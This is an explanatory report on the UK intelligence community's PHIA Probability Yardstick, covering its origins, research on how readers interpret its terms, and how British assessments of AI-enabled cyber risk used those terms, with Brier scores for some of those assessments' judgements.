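# The UK PHIA Probability Yardstick and the Communication of AI Risk

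## What the yardstick says and where it came from

The PHIA Probability Yardstick is the UK government's official scale for turning words of likelihood into probabilities. PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, sets standards for government intelligence analysts. The yardstick has seven steps, each pairing an approved word or phrase, called an estimative term, with a range of percentages.

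British officials have applied the scale to artificial intelligence since 2023. In January 2024, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On the yardstick, "almost certain" starts at about 95%. Readers who have never seen the yardstick may take the phrase to mean 99%, or 80%, or mere emphasis, and so misunderstand the NCSC's estimate. American analysts had the same problem in 1951 and tried a solution that looks much like the British one.

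### The seven terms

The current version dates from March 2025 and comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Estimative term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55 to 75% |
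| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to under 100% |

Six gaps of five percentage points separate the yardstick's ranges, so 30 of the 100 points have no term. An analyst who puts the chance of something at 37% has to choose between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". The gaps are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence organisation that devised the original scale, explained that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

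The gap in the middle also leaves the scale with no term for an even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%. Officials give no separate reason for this, but it forces analysts to choose a side of 50%. The ranges are also uneven. "Likely" spans twenty points, twice as many as the next widest term. If an event is likely, the chance that it will not happen is between 25 and 45%, a range the yardstick splits between two terms. An analyst who rewrites a positive statement as a negative one therefore cannot expect a single term to carry the same information.

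The table shows that analysts have numbers in mind, but the UK government prefers to use words. It says a figure such as 55% would make a judgement look more precise than it is, because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. This is a fair objection to a single figure but a weaker one to a range, since the yardstick itself translates every term into a range. Officials also expect the fixed vocabulary to make writers more disciplined. They advise against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hint at a probability without committing anyone to it. Finally, they say that academic research informed the terms and ranges, and that these match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Psychologists have tested that last claim.

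The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) sets out the rules for using the scale. Analysts should express probability in the yardstick's terms and explain any other wording they use, so an unexplained "might" breaks the standard. A judgement should also be falsifiable, which for PHIA means containing a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The NCSC's sentence has all three, though "increase" is a loose hypothesis because even a small rise would satisfy it.

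A probability term can leave unclear which claim is uncertain. In *The Defence Intelligence Daily 'Intelligence Update'*, Philip Davies, who studies intelligence at Brunel University, examines the daily updates on Ukraine that Defence Intelligence posts online. One from January 2023 said that a particular type of Russian missile, launched from a particular type of bomber, "highly likely struck" a block of flats in Dnipro. Davies points out that a reader cannot tell whether the doubt is about the building being hit at all, this strike having caused the deaths, or the type of missile. He suggests using four more words to say that it is highly likely that the missile which struck the flats was of that type. He thinks the analysts added an approved term as a formality, without first working out which part of the sentence was uncertain.

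### Confidence is a separate rating

The yardstick covers only how probable something is. A second framework covers analytical confidence, which is how sound and stable the basis of the judgement is. For example, a fair die has a one in three chance of landing on five or six, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick, and no further research will change that. An analyst with one doubtful source might also put the chance of a coup next year at one in three and call it "unlikely", but a new report could change that estimate considerably.

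Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using a PHIA evaluation tool with three criteria. "Information base" covers the information and sources behind the assessment, "analytical rigour" covers how the analysts examined that material, and "complexity and volatility" covers the subject itself, including how fast the situation is changing. The UK government also provides for a written statement with the rating, to explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. A reader therefore needs both the probability and the confidence rating for each key judgement. An analyst can coherently write "likely, with low confidence", which does not mean "slightly less than likely".

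### Kent's table

*Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent's 1964 essay for the CIA's in-house journal, describes how he came to want a scale of this kind. Kent headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the US government's most authoritative intelligence papers. In March 1951 the office issued an estimate concluding that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

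A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had had in mind. Kent replied that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other members of the Board of National Estimates, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This shook him more than the chairman's reading had, because the members had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. The Yugoslav paper was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on the other twenty-eight.

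Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to build a table. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven degrees of probability, then attached odds to each. They soon saw that their evidence could not support distinctions that fine, and that even where it could, a phrase would not convey that precision to the reader. So they started again from the numbers and limited themselves to five steps. The table below gives their figures and margins, the resulting ranges, and the yardstick terms that now cover them.

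| Phrase (1964) | Figure and margin | Resulting range | Yardstick terms in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% | almost certain; top of highly likely |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% | most of likely; most of highly likely |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% | realistic possibility; bottom of likely |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% | unlikely |
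| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% | most of remote chance; bottom of highly unlikely |

This table also has gaps, between 12 and 20% and between 60 and 63%, though they look more like a result of rounding than a deliberate choice. In a note to readers directly below the table, Kent explained that "unlikely" meant a chance of about one in four, but the table puts the equivalent phrase, "probably not", at 30%.

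Kent accepted a list of synonyms for each step, because using only five phrases would have made the prose too repetitive. The synonyms for "probable" included the verb phrases "we believe" and "we estimate". But if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which no writer intends. Kent therefore let the adjective or adverb express the odds and treated the verb as a polite formality.

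Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, some wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate, and others laughed. The serious resistance came from people Kent called "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets held that writing about speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and one of them accused him of lending language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which give a rough sense of the odds when nobody has the evidence for "probably", as in a sentence on what Khrushchev "may well have had in the back of his mind". Kent considered this fudging, a way of making an estimate while avoiding responsibility for it.

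Kent conceded one of the poets' arguments, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully a mathematician chooses the word. He added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The objection applies to any official vocabulary, including the British one. PHIA can require analysts to use "unlikely" for 25 to 35%, but it cannot require their readers to interpret the word that way. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary after Foster left, and for more than a decade he went on correcting colleagues one at a time.

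### Where the two scales part

Kent's first rule was that writers must never modify the word "possible". He wanted to reserve it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds nobody can estimate. In ordinary speech, "possible" suggests low odds, below those of "probable". Kent objected to "serious possibility" because the adjective makes the word suggest higher odds, which he thought it was unfit to express.

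"Realistic possibility" is a phrase of this type. British practice nearly reverses Kent's, which allowed "possible" on its own but forbade modifying it. The yardstick includes a modified "possibility", whereas a Defence Intelligence handbook of 2016, which Davies quotes, classes "possible" with "might" and "could" as the probabilistic equivalent of "weasel words". Unlike the phrase that caused the trouble in 1951, "realistic possibility" has a definition, but this helps only readers who have looked it up. The British system also lacks a way to flag a danger without putting odds on it, which the bare "possible" gave American analysts. A low confidence rating comes closest, but it accompanies a probability rather than replacing it.

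The scales also differ at the top. Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym of "almost certain". On the yardstick these are separate steps, 80 to 90% and 95% and above, so a reader who treats them as interchangeable will miss the difference between a one-in-ten chance of error and a one-in-fifty chance. There is some evidence that Kent's contemporaries did treat them as interchangeable. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied Kent's essay, found that intelligence analysts most often read both phrases as 90%.

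For anyone writing about risk, the most awkward difference is in the region around 30%. Kent noted the problem in a footnote. A 30% chance of something grave is a highly significant finding, but an analyst who follows the table has to call the event "unlikely" or "improbable", and the reader will probably think it less likely than the analyst meant. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words.

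An earlier version of the British scale did not have this problem. Davies gives the range of "realistic possibility" as 25 to 50%, a figure from before the current edition. On that scale an analyst would have reported a 30% chance of disaster as a realistic possibility. The current scale puts the same 30% under "unlikely". The revision narrowed "realistic possibility" from 25 points to about ten, which made the phrase much more informative but also brought back the difficulty in the footnote. The phrase now has no fixed value across British documents, so a reader needs to know which edition each document uses.

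### The British line

The British scale is a product of the Iraq war. Before the 2003 invasion, the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues the UK's national assessments. In July 2004, a committee under Lord Butler reported that the dossier had a serious weakness because it did not make clear enough the JIC's warnings about the limits of the underlying intelligence. This criticism concerns confidence more than probability, and the confidence ratings address it more directly than the yardstick does. Davies attributes the failure partly to a difference between professions. The analysts had taken trouble to express their uncertainty, but they used conventions that other analysts understood and politicians could easily misread.

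Two reforms with different origins followed. One was a common scale, the yardstick, which Defence Intelligence says it invented in the early 2000s. Davies traces it to an internal review that Stuart Jack led after the invasion, and reports that the scale was first called the "Uncertainty Yardstick". If both accounts are right, the scale dates from soon after 2003, although the earliest printed copy that Davies cites is in a 2011 military doctrine manual.

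The other reform was the creation of PHIA. The UK government's reply to Butler, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), announced a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis in the Cabinet Office. The holder would advise on recruitment, careers and analytical methods across the intelligence agencies and departments, and develop training for their analysts. The listed duties did not include a scale of probability terms. Later the "Analysis" in the title became "Assessment", and the office came to lead a profession. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* dates the civil service's Intelligence Analysis Profession to 2013, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which includes PHIA, counts more than 1,700 analysts in it. By February 2023 the whole assessment community was using an updated form of the defence scale,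 and the public had begun to see its terms in Defence Intelligence's posts about Ukraine.

Little documentary evidence links the yardstick to Kent. Neither the Ministry of Defence's 2023 account nor the guidance and standards of March 2025 mention him. Davies credits him with being the first to identify the problem, but offers no evidence that Jack's review took anything from his table. The contents of the two scales do not suggest copying either. Their numbers differ, and the British scale has no step for an even chance and includes a phrase of the kind Kent most wanted to abolish. Both are short ordered lists of phrases tied to ranges of probability, but that device was common by the 2000s. Dhami and Mandel (2021) observe in *Words or numbers?* that virtually all intelligence organisations chose it when they reformed after Iraq. Jack's team may well have known Kent's essay, and indirect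 influence is plausible, but the documents establish only a resemblance.

### One word on four scales

Kent also complained that the mathematicians could not agree among themselves. Interpreters of aerial photographs had carefully drawn up their own definitions, in which "possible" meant roughly what he called "probable", and "probable" what he called "almost certain". Official scales still conflict in this way. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, NATO defines its terms in its doctrine on intelligence procedures, and the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has guidance for scientists writing its reports. The IPCC's ranges overlap by design. "Likely" means at least 66%, so an outcome that is virtually certain is also likely.

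The scales differ enough to change the meaning of a message. An event with a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" in a British assessment and "unlikely" in an American one. NATO would call it an "even chance", and the IPCC "about as likely as not".

| Scale | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| UK (PHIA yardstick) | 55–75% | 25–35% |
| US intelligence (Directive 203) | 55–80% | 20–45% |
| NATO | 60–90% | 10–40% |
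| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% |

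## What readers take the words to mean

In 2023 the UK government said that the yardstick "corresponds to the average reader's understanding of each term". In its 2025 guidance, the government weakened this claim by adding "in the context of what they are reading", and it cited no studies to support it. Published experiments support the claim for some terms, including "likely" and "unlikely", but contradict it for "remote chance".

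### Starting from the reader

A committee can ask readers what probability phrases mean to them and fit the ranges to their answers, rather than choose ranges and hope that readers agree. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) tested this approach with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. For each of eight phrases, the analysts rated how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points, could replace the phrase, on a scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". The eleven ratings form a curve, which for "likely" might rise from 50%, peak at 70% and then fall. The researchers averaged the curves for each phrase and set the border between neighbouring phrases where their average curves crossed.

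On average, 79% of the judgements made by 27 British analysts fell inside the ranges built from the Canadian answers, while 56% fell inside the ranges of the scale that Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements matched the official American scale more closely than the British one.

In the same article, Ho and colleagues report a less encouraging result for the general public. They built ranges for four climate-report terms from American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants. Only 27% of the British participants' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's official ranges, although they could consult the IPCC's table. Even the better of the two scales fitted to ordinary usage raised that only to 50%, which suggests a limit to how closely any revision of the yardstick's numbers can match lay readers' interpretations.

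Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, studied the reverse question of which words analysts choose for a known probability. She showed 26 practising analysts from one UK intelligence organisation 11 circles, each with a different share shaded black, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used 145 distinct phrases. They used "unlikely" for chances from 10 to 40% and "possible" for chances from 10 to 60%. Nobody used "realistic possibility", then the official term for a range covering a quarter of the probability scale.

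Some of these results are close to the current yardstick. Dhami's analysts used "highly unlikely" for 10 and 20% and "highly likely" for 80 and 90%, which are the limits of today's ranges. The Defence Intelligence scale of the time defined these terms as below 10% and 75 to 85%. It also defined "unlikely" as 15 to 20%, whereas the British analysts in Ho's study gave the term an average of 28%, close to the middle of its present range. The revision therefore moved several terms towards the evidence, though not necessarily because of it, but kept "realistic possibility".

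Dhami's sample was small, and a spinner is a poor model of an intelligence question because its odds are visible. Her circles also went up in steps of 10%, so they could not show which term analysts would use for a 3% chance.

### The yardstick's own terms

The most direct test of the current vocabulary is *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025). The participants, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, each received a paper chart in which 12 lines joined 12 people to a central point. Each line carried a probability term. Participants judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group by circling a figure on a scale from 0 to 100%. The terms were the yardstick's seven plus the American "roughly even chance". Four terms appeared twice, without warning, to check whether participants gave the same answer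 both times.

The table compares their median readings with the official midpoints. Where Ho and colleagues asked about the same or a nearly identical term, it also shows the average from the British analysts in that study.

| Term | Official midpoint | Dutch participants, median | British analysts, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% | 17% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% | 18% |
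| Unlikely | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% | not asked |
| Likely | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| Highly likely ("very likely" in Ho's study) | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% | 89% |

Five of the seven Dutch medians are within about five points of the official midpoint. Participants badly misread "remote chance", the term that matters most in a report about a rare catastrophe. Although it is the lowest step on the scale, the median participant read it as 30%, the same as "unlikely" and three times as high as "highly unlikely". Individual readings ranged from 5% to 65%, so nobody went below the official upper limit.

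English as a second language probably does not fully explain why readers put "remote chance" too high. The British analysts in Ho's study averaged 17% and the Canadians 23%, both far above the yardstick's upper limit of 5%. The British answers had a standard deviation of about 32 points, which is possible with so low an average only if a minority gave very high figures. Most of the British analysts may therefore have understood the phrase roughly as intended, while a few misread it badly. The Canadians' curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically identical, and the old Defence Intelligence scale treated "remote" and "highly unlikely" as synonyms. The present yardstick gives the two terms separate ranges, although many readers see no difference between them.

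The language objection is stronger for "realistic possibility". The median of 60% is within the official range for "likely", while the official range for "realistic possibility" is below 50%. But Dutch speakers interpret their word for "possible" in unusual ways. Dhami and colleagues cite one earlier study in which they gave it a value of 86%, and another in which it covered 20 to 70%. The 60% median therefore cannot establish that British readers also place the phrase above 50%.

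More recent evidence from a larger and mostly unselected crowd does show that people disagree about what "realistic possibility" means. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an open online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases, and his *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026) reports that "realistic possibility" had the highest variance. American participants gave figures only about 3% higher than British ones for the same phrase, so nationality explains little of the disagreement. Kucharski removed only answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, according to *CAPphrase*, his page documenting the dataset. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they may well have been more interested in the subject than the average reader of a government report.

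Dhami and colleagues concluded that PHIA should stop using "realistic possibility". Their article appeared on 15 March 2025, and the current official guidance, published nine days later, still includes the phrase.

The participants also differed widely on the other terms, with an average of 64 percentage points between the highest and lowest readings of a term. This is a crude measure, since one careless answer can stretch it. Individuals were fairly consistent, however. When a term was repeated, they circled the same figure in 84% of cases, and the average change was three points. The repeated terms were "highly unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely", so the two troublesome phrases were not checked this way. Kucharski's data show the same contrast. *A divided crowd doesn’t mean most people change their answers* (Ponce, 2026) looked at 612 people who were asked twice which of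 two phrases conveyed the higher probability, using pairs that split opinion. About 12% changed their minds, whereas two different people would disagree about 47% of the time. Readers seem to have stable private meanings for these words, which helps to explain the unnoticed disagreement on Kent's Board.

The Dutch study also tested two versions of the chart in which the lines carried no words and instead varied in darkness or thickness. The researchers measured how far each person's estimates rose as the intended probability rose, with 1 as a perfect score. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and the difference between words and darkness was not statistically significant. The official vocabulary thus did little better than unexplained shades of grey, although the scoring for the shades ignored whether a person took dark to mean likely or unlikely.

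The task was artificial, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Participants saw all the terms on one page, which should have helped them put the terms in order, while the reader of a real assessment may see only one or two. Participants also had no surrounding text, so the experiment does not test the government's qualification about context, and no table of official ranges, which a real reader may have. They were analysts and cadets, because the researchers had no access to policymakers. This may matter because, as Dhami and colleagues note, the consumers of intelligence in Wark's survey from the 1960s took the terms to mean lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote them did.

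### Whether showing the numbers helps

British assessments often print the yardstick, so readers can look the terms up. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether this kind of access helps in 2009, using sentences from IPCC reports. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table, and some saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". Everyone gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of what the term meant. Estimates agreed better with the official ranges when the numbers were in the sentence than in either of the other conditions.

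The combined format's advantage held when Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, but agreement was low throughout. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 18.5% with the table and 33.6% with the combined format. Agreement is especially hard to achieve with the IPCC's terms, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than most people's.

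Figures like these depend on how researchers measure agreement. The simplest method is to count how many best estimates fall inside the official range. Another method compares the reader's whole range with the official one, using one of two formulas. Suppose "likely" officially means 55 to 80% and a reader takes it to mean 60 to 75%. One formula divides the overlap (15 points) by the total span of the two ranges (25 points), which gives 60%. The other divides the overlap by the reader's own range (15 points), which gives 100%. Mandel and Irwin prefer the second formula because an analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability lies somewhere between 55 and 80%, so a reader who assumes a narrower range within those limits has not misunderstood the word.

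They applied it to a 2019 experiment by Wintle and colleagues, which had used the first formula. The 924 participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated what the writers meant. The results below use the American scale.

| What readers had | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
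|---|---|---|
| Words only | 51% | 60% |
| A link to the table | 60% | 67% |
| Numbers on hovering over the term | 60% | 68% |
| Combined format | 82% | 83% |

The more lenient formula raised all the scores, but the formats ranked in much the same order as Wintle and colleagues had found. Overlap was nine points higher with a link to the table, the closest of the four formats to official practice, than with no guidance. With the combined format, it was about 31 points higher. "Unlikely" had the lowest agreement of the four terms.

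Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment on the NATO scale, with 1,202 Canadian and American participants in the final analysis. Everyone first saw a version of NATO's table, then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability in words ("likely"), in the combined format ("likely", with 60 to 90% beside it) or in numbers alone. Participants could press a button to reopen the table before estimating the probability the analyst had in mind. Only 54.5% of those who had seen the version with numbers pressed the button.

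When participants saw only the words, their median reading was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the definitions moments earlier. About 40% of their best estimates fell inside NATO's ranges, compared with 69% for both the combined format and numbers alone. Participants who reopened the table did better with the words than those who did not, but still worse than those who were shown numbers.

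The near-identical medians partly reflect a cluster of answers near 50%. In the words-only group, 37% of participants answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% with the combined format and 6% with numbers. Without the answers near 50%, the medians for both terms moved back inside NATO's ranges. Some of these participants may have meant "I don't know". About one in nine gave 50% as their best estimate with practically no range around it, and may not have treated the word as standing for a number. The wording may also have contributed, because the forecast said it was likely or unlikely that *half* of the civilians would survive (or die), and participants unsure what "likely" means could have taken 50% from that. This could exaggerate the failure of words in this experiment, but it cannot explain why the formats ranked in the same order in the American and climate studies.

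Adding the word to the number brought no measurable gain over the number alone, and it can confuse readers. If a report says that an attack is "unlikely (25–35%)", the range defines "unlikely", but a reader could easily take it as the analysts' uncertainty about that attack, which might really run from 20 to 40%. Mandel and Irwin therefore hesitate to recommend the combined format and lean towards numeric ranges alone, which could then express the analysts' actual uncertainty. Ho and colleagues, including Mandel, had earlier recommended combining the two where the evidence does not justify numbers alone, and narrowing the range whenever analysts can be more precise. A narrower range is more informative, but readers then need to know whether a given range defines the word or estimates the probability.

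None of these comparisons of formats used the yardstick or tested British officials. Printing the numbers helped readers on three official scales with different ranges, so it would probably help on the yardstick too. The size of the benefit is harder to predict, because readers who rely on the word alone are more likely to pick a number outside the intended range when that range is narrow. NATO's "likely" spans 30 percentage points, while the yardstick's "unlikely" spans only ten.

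### Understanding and decisions

All these experiments treat the official range as the right answer and score readers on how close they come to it. A reader can score perfectly and still make a poor decision, and a misreading may do no harm if the reader would have made the same decision at 5% and at 30%. Dhami and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how probability words affect decisions much less than how people interpret them.

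Two probability terms can express the same likelihood but draw attention to different outcomes. A writer may mean 30% by both "unlikely" and "a possibility", but the first draws attention to the event not happening and the second to its happening. Dhami and colleagues warn that such terms can work as implicit policy advice. *What's the chance of that?* (University of Tokyo, November 2026) describes research that likewise found that ambiguous positive or negative terms can influence people's choices. If so, "unlikely (25–35%)" could nudge a minister towards doing nothing even when the number is right.

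## How UK assessments of AI risk have used the yardstick

British analysts have printed the yardstick in three public assessments of AI risk and used its terms for many of their main judgements. But they also made many claims in words that are not on the scale, and made some judgements conditional on assumptions whose probability they did not state. None of the three assessments includes a confidence rating.

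### The three documents

The oldest of these assessments is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a paper prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It lists no author, and its sources included intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. The yardstick is the last figure, after the conclusions, so anyone reading from the beginning sees "highly unlikely" and "realistic possibility" before their definitions.

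The other two are the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Both come from NCSC Assessment, a team that describes itself as part of PHIA. They show the yardstick before the key judgements, under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?". The team says it uses the scale "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction".

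The table gives one judgement for each term that the analysts used.

| Term | Annex B, 2023 | NCSC, January 2024 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Less skilled attackers will manage attacks that were beyond them | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | AI will go on making parts of cyber intrusion more effective |
| Highly likely | Criminals' use of AI will accelerate scams, fraud and ransomware | Only actors with good data, expertise and resources will make sophisticated use of AI | The spread of AI tools will give more groups the means to break into systems |
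| Likely | Physical security risks will rise | Easier access for novices will add to the ransomware threat | There will be technical surprise |
| Realistic possibility | AI will speed up fields such as quantum computing | Some states hold enough malware to train an AI model on it | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag |
| Unlikely | AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks will arrive "to 2027" |
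| Highly unlikely | Open models will surpass the leading commercial ones by 2025 | not used | not used |
| Remote chance | not used | not used | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

The analysts used the top of the scale far more than the bottom. "Almost certainly" appears in four of the eight key judgements from 2024 and five of the six from 2025. Most of these judgements are about continuing trends, such as more attacks or more exposed systems. The analysts were probably right to choose such a high probability, but readers can learn little from it about how bad things will get.

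"Remote chance", the term that readers in the experiments misread most badly, occurs only once in the three documents, where it refers to a good outcome. The NCSC wrote that because there is a remote chance of universal access to AI for defence, there will "almost certainly" be a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems. The two terms are consistent, since a chance below 5% of universal access leaves a chance above 95% of a divide. A reader who took "remote chance" as 30% would find the sentence illogical and might correct the mistake, so the context gives some of the help that the UK government expects it to give. None of the documents uses the phrase for a rare AI catastrophe, where a reader would not have this help.

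### Claims outside the scale

Annex B uses its vaguest wording for the most serious harms. It says that generative AI "has the potential to" enhance terrorists' capabilities, including weapons development and attack planning. It also says that the barriers to chemical, biological and radiological weapons have been falling and that AI "could accelerate this trend". The yardstick gives no probability range for either phrase. Annex B does use a yardstick term for the reassuring part of its terrorism judgement, that the need for physical supplies will "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. Readers can therefore tell that this obstacle has at least a 95% chance of lasting, but not how likely AI is to help terrorists despite it.

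Comparisons cause a similar problem. The UK government judged that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware. An outcome that is less likely than one with an 85% chance could still have a 70% chance.

The NCSC departs from the scale most often by writing a plain "will". In 2024 it wrote that generative AI "will make it difficult for everyone" to tell whether an email or a password reset request is genuine. The yardstick stops short of 100%, so in writing "will" the NCSC either claims more certainty than the scale allows or leaves out a probability term that its analysts had in mind. The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which means a 25 to 35% chance on the yardstick, but then wrote that skilled cyber actors "will need to remain in the loop", which, read alone, rules such attacks out.

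The 2024 paper also has a table of how much AI will help different kinds of attacker, graded from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". These grades measure the size of an effect, not its probability. One cell, on malware and other tools for the most capable states, instead reads "realistic possibility of uplift", which gives the rough probability of uplift but not its size. Elsewhere the NCSC hedged twice, judging it "a realistic possibility" that expertise and resources "may become less important over time". Because "may" already expresses possibility, it is unclear what the 40 to 50% range for "realistic possibility" applies to.

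PHIA's current standards, which call for an explanation of any wording outside the yardstick, date from March 2025, so they do not apply to the two earlier documents. The NCSC's 2025 assessment came out about six weeks after the standards and does not explain its departures from the yardstick.

### Assumptions and confidence

The NCSC assumed in its 2024 assessment that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period covered, and said this assumption needed to be kept under review. Every probability in the paper is therefore conditional on there being no such breakthrough. To work out an overall probability, a reader would also need the chance of a breakthrough, which the NCSC did not give.

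The difference can be large enough to change the term. For example, the judgement that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely" before 2025 could mean a probability of 30%. If, purely for illustration, a breakthrough had a 10% chance and would have made those uses certain, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100%, or 37%, which lies in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility".

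In 2025 the NCSC judged that there was a realistic possibility (40 to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". It attached this condition only to that judgement. Better defences would presumably reduce the risk, so the overall probability is probably below 40 to 50%. It may not be far below, because the NCSC also judged it almost certain that a large proportion of systems will fail to keep pace.

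All three documents contain the kind of remarks that a confidence rating would summarise. The UK government called the implications of generative AI "challenging to assess", partly because experts disagreed about how to measure what models can do. The NCSC warned that the subject was changing fast. These cautions are general, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysts were more confident in their view on open models than in their view on automated hacking, or which judgement a single new piece of evidence might overturn.

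### Scoring some of the judgements

A judgement with a probability and a deadline can be checked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A yardstick term covers a range of probabilities, so it has a range of scores. If an "unlikely" event does not happen, the score runs from 0.25² = 0.06 to 0.35² = 0.12. If it does happen, the score runs from 0.65² = 0.42 to 0.75² = 0.56.

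The deadlines for three judgements in Annex B have passed. Much of the evidence on these judgements comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, remained behind the leading commercial ones. The AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, put the gap at four months based on an index of general benchmarks and eight months based on the length of tasks models can complete.

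Generative AI also did not fully automate hacking. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level cyber tasks, but models still struggled in a simulated network where an attack had to succeed at several stages.

The UK government thought the pace of AI development was unlikely to slow, and it did not. AISI found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, cites a longer series. In that series, the length of software task that models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months.

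The NCSC's judgement on fully automated advanced attacks has not yet been proved right or wrong, but the trend since May 2025 has moved against it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends. By December 2026 the NCSC itself was describing a leap in attackers' tools, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. These developments make a fully automated advanced attack look more probable than it did, but a model's capability in tests is not the same as an attack with no skilled person involved.

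| Judgement | Outcome | Lowest probability in range | Midpoint | Highest probability in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models surpass commercial ones: highly unlikely (10–20%) | No | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| AI fully automates hacking: unlikely (25–35%) | No | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Development slows: unlikely (25–35%) | No | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks: unlikely (25–35%) | Open; if no | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
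| | Open; if yes | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

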